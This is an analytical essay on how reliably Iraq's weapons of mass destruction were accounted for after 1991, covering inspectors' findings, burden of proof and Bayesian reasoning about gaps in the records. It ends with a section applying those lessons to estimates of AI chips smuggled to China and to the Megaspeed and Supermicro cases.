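Iraq's main claim, that it had destroyed its hidden weapons in 1991, was therefore true. But many of the supporting details it gave were false, and some Iraqi officials kept defending them until after the invasion.

Iraq had better evidence about its missiles than it gave the inspectors. The papers tracing the imported missiles by serial number were probably prepared for technical meetings with UNSCOM in early 1998, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Resolving the Retained Scud-Variant Missile Question*. Iraq reportedly never handed them over. UNMOVIC said the group's work did not change the UN's own count.

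### Forty-eight hours to destroy everything

The group's account of the chemical weapons came mostly from Mahmud Faraj Bilal, a former deputy head of the chemical programme who had supervised their destruction. Bilal said that at the end of June 1991 Amer Rashid telephoned and ordered him to destroy all hidden chemical and biological munitions within 48 hours. When Bilal replied that this was impossible, Rashid told him to use the air force and the missile force. Bilal collected colleagues from Al Muthanna, the main chemical weapons plant, and went from one storage site to the next.

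UNSCOM had believed that Iraq deliberately destroyed the weapons in a way that nobody could reconstruct. Bilal's account suggests that haste would have left poor records anyway. About a month after the rest of the destruction, somebody remembered that 10 tons of an ingredient for mustard agent were still in Samarra. Bilal's colleagues burned it, and Iraq never declared it. If the men in charge could forget that much, they did not have a complete list in 1991 and could hardly have given the inspectors one later.

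The group called its dependence on Bilal "a weakness in our analysis". Other sources supported parts of what he said, and UN excavations had confirmed some of it. But Bilal had also helped prepare the weapons, so he had reason to protect himself.

Other witnesses contradicted the UN's record of Iraq's R-400 chemical bombs. Iraq had spread about 1,024 of them among its airbases, and the UN had accepted that all were accounted for. Several sources told the group that Iraqi forces had dropped a small number on Shia rebels in March 1991. Iraq had listed those bombs as destroyed instead of used, which concealed an attack on its own people but left the balance unchanged, as with the missiles fired in secret tests.

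Iraq had declared three VX bombs as storage tests, but the group also reported that Iraqi forces had dropped them on Iran in 1988. UNMOVIC noted that the report gave no source or supporting evidence for this. The group did not explain the VX traces on the missile warheads. Bilal repeated that the 20 chemical warheads had contained only the mixture of alcohols.

### Bombs that may never have been missing

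Bilal also offered an explanation for the missing biological bombs. He now thought that the diary behind Iraq's figure of 157 filled bombs was inaccurate. He said that Iraqi officials had since watched a video of inspectors supervising the destruction of empty bombs at Al Muthanna in 1991, and had recognised some from the biological batch:

| | Iraq's account, late 1990s | Bilal's account, after the invasion |
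|---|---|---|
| Filled and destroyed at the firing range | 157 | 133–134 |
| Destroyed empty at Al Muthanna | 37 | 60–61 |
| Defective and thrown into a river | 6 | 6 |
| **Total** | **200** | **199–201** |

If Bilal was right, about two dozen of the bombs that UNMOVIC was looking for had never held any agent, and UNSCOM had watched their destruction. UNMOVIC had counted the remains of 128 bombs, so only five or six would still be missing instead of 29.

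The figures call for caution. Bilal's figure for the firing range equals the number of bombs Iraq said it had dug up there in early 2003, so he may have chosen it to match. Only 30 of the bombs in the video had the black stripe that marked most of the biological ones, and UNSCOM had recorded 58 destroyed at Al Muthanna, not 60 or 61. The group kept the older total and judged that the fragments of up to 25 bombs might still be in the ground. It dug further at the range but found nothing more.

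It also remained unclear what had been in the biological missile warheads. Bilal said nobody knew how many warheads held each agent, because nobody had kept records when they were filled. His account is more believable than the exact but changing numbers Iraq had given UNSCOM.

### Anthrax near the palace

Iraq had disposed of some of its leftover anthrax away from Al Hakam and never told the UN, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*. In April 1991, staff of Rihab Taha, who ran the bacterial weapons programme, moved anthrax and botulinum toxin from Al Hakam to a bungalow at Radwaniyah, on the edge of Baghdad. Instead of returning the agent to Al Hakam for disposal as planned, they treated it chemically and dumped it at Radwaniyah, among barracks of the Special Republican Guard and within sight of one of Saddam's palaces.

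Those involved told the group that they had been too frightened to tell the regime. They also said that changing their story would only complicate matters with the UN and would not affect the material balance. They were right about the balance, because a litre counts as destroyed wherever it is poured out. But the location mattered a great deal for verification, because UNSCOM had been testing the soil at Al Hakam for evidence of anthrax, some of which had been poured out elsewhere.

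Inspectors had asked about additional storage sites many times. The Washington Times (2005) reported that Taha's silence in 2003 strengthened suspicions that Iraq still had biological weapons and so contributed to the American decision to invade. It is hard to know how much one confession would have changed, given everything else Washington was citing. The group judged that the deception had removed any possibility of the UN accepting Iraq's account.

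Other containers had an even more confused history. In January 1991, staff took several one-cubic-metre tanks of botulinum toxin and 340 litres of *Clostridium perfringens* to an airfield in western Iraq. Somebody later drove the tanks around Baghdad on a lorry until September or October, though Iraq officially claimed they were destroyed in July. At the Al Azzizziyah firing range, a man who took part in the destruction reported that three tanks of anthrax were gone, but the range officer had logged only two. Bilal said that digging in early 2003 uncovered parts of the third, but others who were there did not confirm this.

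Like UNSCOM, the group could not fully account for Iraq's biological weapons program. Of 47 mobile tanks and small fermenters that could have held biological agent, 22 were missing.

The group concluded that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres of anthrax that it never declared. One participant said that production at Al Hakam continued until the day before the 1991 war, and an assistant manager at Daura remembered smelling peptone near a closed-off part of the factory two or three times a week. UNMOVIC was therefore probably right to suspect undeclared production. But most witnesses said the anthrax was destroyed in 1991, so UNMOVIC's estimate of what Iraq had made was a poor guide to what it still had in 2003. UNMOVIC suggested that samples from Radwaniyah could help confirm the witnesses' account.

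### The 550 shells

The fate of the mustard shells was still unclear. Most officials repeated that the shells had burned in an accident near Karbala. But Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, who had run the Military Industrialisation Commission in the last years of the regime, said the Special Republican Guard had kept all 550 at Suwayrah, south-east of Baghdad, until at least early 2003. He said a high-level committee had discussed them and decided to declare them shortly before the invasion.

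Amer Rashid agreed that the committee had discussed mustard shells in February or March 2003, but said it had been trying to work out how burned shells in two places were connected. Hossam Amin remembered no discussion of Suwayrah. The Survey Group did not find the shells and remained concerned that they might exist. If true, Huwaysh's story would be an important exception to Iraq's claim, but it comes from one man, and the others who should have known about it gave different accounts.

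### Missing papers and hidden ones

Many of the gaps thus came from poor records, hurried destruction and officials who had improvised and then kept quiet. Duelfer warned that "one should not look for much of an audit trail" in Saddam's government, as The Washington Times (2004) reported. Conetta (2003) had already argued in *Disarming Iraq* that inspectors were relying on a fragile assumption that Iraq could produce a detailed and consistent account if it wanted to. He noted that the Pentagon had chronic trouble with its own accounts in peacetime.

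But Iraq also hid some of the records it did have. In late 2002, weeks before UNMOVIC arrived, Amin's staff reportedly received an order to collect every document that showed a discrepancy between the number of chemical and biological munitions Iraq had made and the number it had used or destroyed. They filled 16 boxes, which went to the intelligence service to be hidden or disposed of. These papers might have explained some of the gaps or made them look worse. Officials apparently had no weapons to hide, but they still thought the discrepancies were dangerous.

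Iraq was also concealing newer activities. It had drawn up plans for missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 km, according to the Iraq Inquiry, though none reached production. A scientist had kept vials of bacteria from the biological programme until the group recovered them in 2003. Inspectors were right to think that Iraq was still breaking the rules, though not with the old weapons.

### Why Iraq behaved as it did

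Iraq's reasons changed between 1991 and 2003. In the week after the Security Council passed resolution 687, General al-Saadi called together the heads of the weapons programmes, who brought inventories and suggestions about what to hide. They drew up options ranging from declaring everything to declaring nothing, and Hussein Kamel combined parts of them. Most officials expected the inspections to last a couple of months. Officials later gave the Iraq Survey Group different reasons for keeping weapons at that stage, including a wish to deter the United States, fear of Iran and Israel, and embarrassment about the nuclear and biological programmes.

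These reasons do not explain why Iraq failed to clear up the record once the weapons were gone. One well-known answer is that Saddam was bluffing. According to PBS (2004), Duelfer said Saddam had wanted the world to think he was better armed than he was. Iran is the obvious audience for a bluff, since Iraq believed chemical weapons had saved it in the war between the two countries.

The Iraq Survey Group also named Iran as the main reason Saddam wanted to rebuild his arsenal after sanctions, but that is a separate claim, because he could have planned to rearm later without pretending to be armed already. The evidence for the plan was mostly indirect. Huwaysh said that Saddam asked him in 1999 how long it would take to set up chemical weapons production. He answered that mustard would take six months, and Saddam never raised it again. UNMOVIC complained that the report often gave no evidence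 for its judgements about Iraq's intentions.

The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes the idea of a deliberate bluff. Her *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) draws on the regime's own records, which American forces had captured. She argues that a state that has cheated and wants to come clean must decide how much to admit, because each confession may bring more punishment and suspicion instead of relief. She says Iraq's leaders disagreed about how to handle this and struggled to make subordinates obey orders to cooperate. She attributes Iraq's contradictory behaviour to these problems more than to any plan to keep its enemies guessing.

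Gregory Koblentz's *Saddam versus the Inspectors* (2018) puts more weight on the regime's fear for its own survival. The agencies that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam, so openness about the weapons threatened his security. Iraq had some grounds for this fear. Conetta wrote that senior American officials too often confirmed Iraqi leaders' belief that sanctions were aimed at the regime and not just its weapons.

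The behaviour of Iraqi officials in 2002 fits Braut-Hegghammer's account better than it fits the idea that Iraq was bluffing. Before the inspectors returned, Vice President Taha Ramadan addressed more than 400 scientists and threatened dire consequences if the inspectors found anything that delayed the end of sanctions. Huwaysh made scientists personally responsible for any banned item that turned up. A government that wanted to look armed would have had little reason to make these threats. But the threats also gave anyone who knew of a forgotten drum or an undeclared dump a strong reason to say nothing. Rihab Taha and her colleagues were in this position.

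The explanations are compatible, and Saddam may still have welcomed some doubt in Tehran about whether Iraq had the weapons. They differ mainly on whether Iraq could have been believed if it had tried harder. Saddam could have stopped bluffing if that was what he was doing, but if Braut-Hegghammer is right, he would have needed subordinates to admit what they had hidden from him and foreign governments to reward the admission.

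### Old munitions and new gaps

The Iraq Survey Group found 53 chemical weapons between March 2003 and September 2004, by UNMOVIC's count, all made before 1991. One was an artillery shell designed to mix its ingredients into the nerve agent sarin. Insurgents had tried to use the shell as a roadside bomb, apparently as an ordinary explosive. In September 2003 a factory official handed over a chemical bomblet and said a worker had kept it at home to protect it from looters. The group could not tell whether Iraq had ever declared these weapons or tried to destroy them, and it expected more to turn up.

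In 2014 C. J. Chivers reported in *The New York Times* that American troops had found roughly 5,000 chemical warheads, shells and bombs between 2004 and 2011. All dated from before 1991. Some were empty, but many still contained mustard agent or the remains of sarin, and several soldiers were injured.

UNSCOM had listed only about 650 filled munitions as missing. The comparison with the 5,000 is rough, because some of those were empty and others may have been wrecks that inspectors already knew about. Still, many probably came from parts of the account that nobody had been worrying about, such as weapons that Iraq said it had used in the 1980s or lost in the bombing. They were scattered, corroded and in many cases unrecognisable as chemical weapons, so they were not the arsenal that Washington had described. But they made up about 2 per cent of the more than 200,000 munitions Iraq had acquired,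 and inspectors had missed them during seven years of inspections.

The war also left new gaps in the accounting. When UNMOVIC left in March 2003, it was still supervising the destruction of the Al Samoud 2 missiles, and 25 missiles and 326 engines remained. The Iraq Survey Group later could not reconcile the inventory, although inspectors had tracked the missiles only weeks before the invasion and the United States and its allies by then controlled the country. The group estimated that up to 36 missiles were unaccounted for. It also found that Iraq had imported more than 680 engines of the type used in the missiles but had declared only 380, and it did not report what had become of them.

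## After 2004: who must prove what, and how to read a gap

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq's main claim was true, which raised the question of whether inspectors and governments had been wrong to doubt it. Part of the answer depends on who had the burden of proof, which Iraq and UNSCOM never agreed on. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare that it had met its obligations. UNSCOM replied that the Security Council had required Iraq to disclose everything and the inspectors to verify what it disclosed.

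### Who should have to prove it

UNSCOM argued that Iraq's rule, which made inspectors prove their case, would carry a high risk of serious error because Iraq controlled access to the most basic information. A factory manager knows how many bombs the factory filled, but an inspector who arrives years later does not. Tax authorities ask taxpayers for receipts for much the same reason. Under Iraq's rule, a state that hid its weapons well enough would get its file closed.

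UNSCOM's rule does not work when a state has destroyed the evidence along with the weapons. Although Iraq had only itself to blame, by 1998 even an honest Iraqi official could not have produced the turbo pumps that Iraq said it had melted. Conetta suggested that by 1997 Iraq may have been unable to meet the inspectors' standard for closing the biological file.

The inspectors did not believe that the evidence was gone. UNSCOM had often found or received documents that Iraq had said no longer existed. In June 1998 Al-Sahaf and colleagues told Council members that Iraq had handed over about 300 documents, totaling more than 2,000 pages, on its home-built missile engines and had no others. In an oral report for UNMOVIC in March 2003, Blix reasoned that if Iraq could name the people who had carried out the secret destruction, it must also have records of the quantities. The Iraq Survey Group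 later heard of 16 boxes of hidden papers on discrepancies, but also that nobody had recorded which agent went into which warhead. The inspectors were therefore asking for some records that Iraq was hiding and others that had never existed, and they could not tell which were which.

Iraq also had a better argument than its August demand. Al-Saadi said several chief inspectors had told Iraq that a zero balance for one major component, such as engines, would be enough to confirm its account of the others. This approach leaves the burden of proof on the inspected state but lets that state use whatever evidence has survived. It could have settled the question of the imported missiles, but not of the weapons for which inspectors had no comparable count.

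### What kind of negative a state can prove

A claim that weapons no longer exist can be checked when it refers to a fixed list of objects, each of which should leave something to find. For example, inspectors used engine remains to confirm that 83 of 85 particular missiles no longer existed. But nobody can prove in practice that there is no banned weapon anywhere in Iraq, because they would have to rule out every farm, cellar and stretch of desert.

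Many useful claims fall between these two. Inspectors could not rule out a single buried shell or a forgotten vial of bacteria, but they had a fair chance of ruling out chemical shells spread over many depots or large-scale anthrax production.

A bounded claim is also only as reliable as the source of the boundary. That source was the supplier for the imported missiles and Iraq itself for the biological bombs. Blix raised the same problem with anthrax in March 2003, saying that even if new technology could measure how much Iraq had dumped, inspectors would still need to establish how much it had made.

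Robert Jervis (2011) argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* that missing evidence counts against a claim when the claim implies that the evidence should be there. He is replying to Donald Rumsfeld, the US defense secretary, who liked to say that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. If Iraq had been rebuilding its centrifuge programme, for example, it should have been looking for other centrifuge parts as well as aluminium tubes, and there was no sign that it was. Such an absence counts for more the more likely investigators were to notice the activity if it was happening.

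### A worked example

Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that a state still has a useful stock of banned weapons and that it has none. The analyst then learns that the state's accounts have a gap, that it has been concealing things, and that a search has found nothing. For each piece of evidence, the analyst estimates how probable it would be if the weapons existed and how probable it would be if they did not. Dividing the one estimate by the other gives a ratio, and multiplying the current odds by this ratio gives the new odds. This method of revising a probability as evidence arrives is known as Bayesian updating. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the Iraqi case:

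| Evidence | Probability if weapons remain | Probability if none remain | New odds | Belief that weapons remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 1.00 | 50% |
| A gap in the accounts | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 54% |
| Concealment | 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.26 | 69% |
| A search that finds nothing | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 40% |

The gap changes the analyst's belief by only four percentage points. A state that destroyed its weapons in secret and kept poor records would probably have a gap whether or not it had held some back, so the gap is weak evidence that it did. The gap would be much stronger evidence in a state with good records and witnessed destruction. If such a state would show a gap only 10 per cent of the time when it had held nothing back, the same gap would raise the analyst's belief from 50 to 90 per cent.

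The final figure of 40 per cent depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Final belief |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| A state without weapons would conceal things only 10% of the time | 77% |
| A state without weapons would conceal things 90% of the time | 27% |
| The search would miss the weapons 90% of the time | 67% |
| The analyst starts at 80% instead of 50% | 73% |
| The analyst starts at 20% | 14% |

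For Iraq, the hardest thing to estimate was how often a state without weapons would act as if it had something to hide. Someone who thought this almost never happened would have treated Iraq's lies as close to proof that it had weapons. But Iraq was also hiding its past work and protecting Saddam's security, and anyone who knew that would have given the lies much less weight.

The method can also mislead an analyst who counts the same evidence twice. According to UNSCOM, Iraq had deliberately destroyed its weapons in a way that nobody could reconstruct, so the gaps in its accounting and its concealment partly had the same cause. Searches can overlap too. Another search as good as the one in the example would lower the analyst's belief from 40 to 17 per cent, but only if it had an independent chance of finding what the earlier one missed. If the weapons are buried where no team thinks to look,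 the analyst may learn little more from ten searches than from one.

Writing these probabilities down forces an analyst to consider how the evidence would look if the state had nothing. Nobody knows the probabilities, and a figure such as 40 per cent looks more exact than it is. But analysts who avoid numbers still have to make the same judgements, and their readers may misunderstand them. According to Jervis, the official British inquiry into the intelligence on Iraq found that readers took "likely" and "probable" to mean slightly different things, while the agencies used them interchangeably.

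### How the intelligence agencies read the evidence

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies said in a joint assessment, the National Intelligence Estimate, that Iraq probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. A presidential commission that later investigated the error found, in its *Case Study* (2005) on Iraq, that the figure rested largely on accounting discrepancies and on Iraq's capacity to produce chemical agents. The agencies had admitted that they had little specific information about the stockpile, but had not explained how much they were relying on the discrepancies. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the public version of the estimate left out the sentence "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD program."

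Analysts started from the idea that Iraq probably still had weapons. The commission did not blame them for this, but it objected that the idea "hardened into a presumption", so that they came to require proof that Iraq had none. American policy placed the burden of proof on Iraq, but the commission said the intelligence agencies should have used a more objective standard of their own.

This distinction removes much of the difficulty in the dispute between Iraq and UNSCOM. A burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive, such as whether sanctions stay in place, but it doesn't affect how likely the weapons are to exist. At the end of the worked example, the state has failed to prove that it has no weapons, yet more likely than not it has none. The Security Council could reasonably have kept sanctions in place while its members' intelligence services reported that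 Iraq probably had no weapons.

Some analysts had set the standard of proof so high that almost nothing could meet it. CIA nuclear specialists told the commission that only a very well-placed and reliable human source could have convinced them that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme. The CIA may have had such sources. The National Security Archive reports that the agency had recruited Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, and secretly approached Iraqi scientists, that all of them denied the weapons existed, and that the intelligence agencies largely discounted what they said. But Jervis notes that accounts of what Sabri said differ, and that senior intelligence officials took his information as strong confirmation that Iraq had weapons.

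Analysts also misread failed searches. Jervis quotes a memo on mobile biological weapons plants in which the CIA argued that "years of fruitless searches" by UNSCOM "indicate they are well hidden". That inference is sound only if one already knows the plants exist. A search is at least as likely to find nothing if the plants don't exist as if they do, so a failed search can never make their existence more likely. By April 2003 inspectors had carried out more than 2,000 inspections without finding a hidden store, and Conetta argued that this should have increased confidence that Iraq had no large one.

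Other evidence seemed stronger than it was because analysts had not asked how often it would appear in an innocent country. Most of the agencies took Iraq's use of front companies to buy aluminium tubes as a sign of a nuclear programme, but Iraq also used front companies to buy legitimate goods. In 2002 analysts noticed more activity at Iraqi ammunition depots and concluded that Iraq was moving chemical weapons. The commission found that the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites since 2001, and that the analysts had not known how much it had increased. Much of the apparent rise in activity may therefore have come from taking more photographs.

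Mistakes about one kind of weapon also led to mistakes about others. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that the chemical analysts had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a programme. Then a source code-named Curveball described mobile biological weapons plants, which turned out to be invented. The analysts reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. Jervis thinks such reasoning can be legitimate, since several uncertain reports may support one another, but says the agencies should have made clear that they were using it.

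### How wrong the agencies should have been

The commission thought the agencies could have come much closer to the truth. Jervis thinks better analysis would have made them less certain without changing their conclusion. To him, the most reasonable judgement was that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical and perhaps biological weapons. He compares the evidence to a case strong enough to win a civil suit but not a criminal trial. He points out that even the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war believed Iraq had active programmes. He also notes that the truth was hard to believe, including the scientists' reason for keeping quiet about the anthrax dumped near the palace.

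Jervis also accuses the Senate Intelligence Committee, which ran another inquiry, of treating inferences as reasonable only if they turned out to be correct. He doubts that investigators would have criticised the same methods if the weapons had existed. The CIA's own review, declassified in 2012, makes a narrower criticism. In a passage quoted by PJ Media (2012), it says that analysts did not spend enough time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that most of what Iraq was saying by the end of 1995 was accurate.

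Jervis's "probably" is easy to defend for October 2002, when inspectors had been out of Iraq for almost four years, but harder to defend for March 2003. Suppose that before UNMOVIC arrived, an analyst had been 80 per cent sure that Iraq had a weapons stock, and thought that the inspectors would miss a real stock half the time. After the inspectors had searched for several months and found none, the analyst should have been about 67 per cent sure. The British inquiry said that the inspectors had had time to follow up only half of the British leads, so allowing for a poor search was reasonable. But according to Jervis, the agencies did not reassess their conclusions, and the inquiry called their lack of interest "odd". He suspects that analysts stopped looking closely once they realised that the war would happen anyway.

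One defence of the agencies is that underestimating Iraq's weapons could have killed far more people than overestimating them. That risk would justify giving soldiers protective suits even if the chance of hidden anthrax were only 40 per cent, but it would not justify reporting the chance as 90 per cent. Analysts told the commission that they had leaned towards the worst case because American troops would soon face whatever Iraq had, but they did not explain this to readers of the October 2002 estimate. The CIA had been more open in a paper on possible links between Iraq and al-Qaeda, where it said it had been deliberately aggressive in connecting the evidence.

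### What a state gains by coming clean

So far the state's behaviour has been treated as fixed, but it depends partly on how others will respond. A state that is considering a confession can compare how much it would improve the chance of relief with what it would cost. In symbols, confessing pays only if

**(chance of relief after confessing − chance of relief after denying) × value of relief > cost of confessing**

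If inspectors treat an honest but undocumented confession like a lie, the two chances are equal and the left side is zero. Confessing then has only drawbacks, which may include new questions, embarrassed allies and punished officials.

Braut-Hegghammer sees this dilemma behind Iraq's behaviour. The historian Gudrun Harrer, in a passage reproduced in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020), gives the example of a filament-winding machine that inspectors seemed to have forgotten. If Iraq had admitted having it, the inspectors would have asked what else it had left out.

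Harrer also blames Iraq's early habit of admitting, with few exceptions, only what inspectors would have discovered anyway. Such admissions are poor evidence of honesty, because a state that was still cheating would make them too. An admission of something inspectors were unlikely to find is much more convincing, but states have the least reason to make such admissions unless they expect something in return.

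In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter in a 2025 book on coercion, Reid Pauly argues that the main obstacle was that the United States could not convincingly promise to stop punishing Iraq if it complied, and that Baghdad therefore doubted sanctions would ever end. The formal rules did not remove that doubt, because the Security Council had to agree that Iraq had complied and any permanent member could veto that decision.

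Rewarding undocumented confessions could teach other states to burn their records, claim that they have disarmed and keep some of the weapons. One answer is to set the penalty for unwitnessed destruction in advance and make it smaller than the penalty for continued denial. The penalty could be more intrusive monitoring, which the Amorim panel had proposed for questions that Iraq left unresolved. An honest state would then have a reason to confess, but a dishonest one might accept the same terms and hide the weapons it had kept, so the arrangement works only if the monitoring makes hiding them risky.

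None of this would have helped Iraq if Washington had decided to invade regardless of what the accounts showed. Jervis believes that by early 2002 new intelligence would not have changed President Bush's mind, though he thinks Powell and many Democrats supported the war only because they believed Iraq's weapons capabilities were growing. The political science blog post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* also argues that honest intelligence mistakes did not cause the invasion.

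Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians of the war into two schools. One holds that the Bush administration mainly wanted to protect the United States from Iraqi weapons and their possible links with terrorists. If so, a more careful reading of the gaps in Iraq's accounts might have weakened the case for war. The other holds that the administration mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. In that case, even perfect accounts might not have saved the regime, and the Iraqi officials who saw little to gain from disclosure were right about Washington.

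## 2023 to 2026: how complete the records of AI chips are

Most countries buy their AI chips from abroad, so anyone who wanted to count them could start with the supplier's records, as UNSCOM did with the imported missiles. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, knows how many it has sold, but nobody has an equally good record of where they went next. In April 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Diversion and resale* that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and the unit allows chips of different strengths to be added up.

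The smuggling is a response to American export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The smugglers are mostly traders seeking profit, but a government that wanted to understate its stock of chips could exploit the same weaknesses in the records.

### What an account could draw on

The maker's sales figures and serial numbers are the natural source for the *made* and *imported* entries in a material balance. But Nvidia sells many chips to companies that build them into servers and sell the servers to cloud firms or resellers. After two or three sales, the maker may not know who has a given chip.

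Customs records show which country a shipment went to. Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI could use trade data to trace where they went. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent, including chips that China made itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) puts China's share of the number of chips higher, at about 18 per cent. The average chip in China was therefore about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere, which a count of chips alone would not show.

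The choice of unit also causes confusion about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 466,000 chips, but it sounds much lower than Epoch AI's central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents.

Data-centre owners have the most direct evidence, because they can physically check their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Inspectors could count most of the American stock by visiting a handful of companies with orderly records. They would have more trouble with resellers and small cloud firms, where most of the known smuggling took place.

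### Customs records that disagree

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all AI servers, it would amount to roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents at the prices Epoch AI used for its largest smuggling cases.

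Two countries' records of the same trade rarely match, and some of the reasons are innocent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from a company that sells data on the chip industry, points out that China's figure for servers from Taiwan is 75 times Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so a server built in Taiwan that reaches China through Malaysia counts as Taiwanese in China's records and as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

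This rule could distort the Malaysian comparison in either direction, so the $3.2 billion is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Servers built in Malaysia and sold legally through Hong Kong would widen the gap without any smuggling, while servers built in Taiwan and smuggled through Malaysia might not show up in it.

The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which China may buy freely. Nanos and colleagues argue from the prices that many of the servers shipped were AI servers. Shipments from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. These prices are better evidence than the gap itself, though they mostly concern 2026, when the average price jumped.

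China's figure is probably higher because selling these chips is legal in China, so the importer has little reason to deceive Chinese customs, while the exporter has good reason to deceive Malaysian customs. An agreement that limited China's chips would remove this advantage of the Chinese records by giving the importer a reason to deceive customs too.

False declarations are a known problem on the Malaysian side. In June 2026 customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers worth 52.9 million ringgit that the shipper had declared as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes another seizure, reported in October, of servers labelled "electric components". Servers declared this way are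 not counted in the export figures for servers. Malaysia has required permits and 30 days' notice for exports of American AI chips only since 14 July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025), so no permit records exist for most of the two years that Epoch AI compared.

Searching for individual shipments finds much less. C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a per cent of the gap in the Malaysian figures. C4ADS counted only chips that were explicitly named in the documents, and smugglers presumably try to avoid naming them.

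### Megaspeed: 136,000 imported, 86,000 found

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia. According to press reporting that Epoch AI quotes, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion with their servers, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. That leaves about 50,000, more than a third, unaccounted for.

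The gap of 50,000 chips would include any that were in a warehouse, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's estimate of how many had reached China allowed for the possibility that none had.

American officials have confirmed the investigation but not the gap. According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), published on 17 November, the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the case as a criminal investigation. The statement announces no charges and gives no number of chips. Megaspeed denies breaking the law and has hired outside lawyers to investigate,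 according to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026).

Since February 2025, Singapore has been running its own investigation into possible false declarations connected with server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*). So at least three governments or companies had looked into Megaspeed's purchases by the middle of 2025, but more than a year later nobody had published an official count of what it had bought and what it still had.

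### Supermicro and the dummy servers

The largest smuggling case involves people connected to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), an American server maker. On 19 March 2026 the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against three of them, including a co-founder, according to FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026). The indictment does not name Supermicro.

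Prosecutors allege that the three sold $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company, which passed them on to China. In the passages Epoch AI quotes, the indictment states that most of these servers went to China, but it gives a figure only for April and May 2025, $510 million. Epoch AI converted the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, by assuming that half were B200s, a newer and stronger model. At the same rate, $510 million comes to about 29,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate for this case could therefore vary almost fivefold, depending on how much of the indictment one accepts.

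According to the indictment, the front company did not have the space to store or use so many servers. Inspectors can look for such mismatches by comparing a buyer's purchases with its floor space and electricity supply, much as UNMOVIC compared Iraq's declared anthrax with the capacity of its fermenters. An owner who has bought more servers than the building can power must be keeping some elsewhere.

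BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the defendants allegedly passed audits by using false documents and dummy equipment. A dummy would be especially effective if it were labeled with the serial number of the server it replaced, because an auditor who compared the labels with the sales records would find that every number matched.

A number on a sticker is much easier to move than one on the missile engines that UNSCOM examined. Auditors can usually detect a copied number because it turns up twice, but only if someone inspects both objects. If the real server is in a Chinese data centre that no auditor can enter, they will count only the copy. Opening the server is a better check, as is switching it on and verifying the chip's identity electronically, using a secret key that recent Nvidia chips contain for this purpose. If somebody has shredded the chip, neither the label nor the key helps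 much.

### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and reach a user in China, so researchers can try to count it at either point.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed the publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The alleged Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, and raised it to account for undetected cases.

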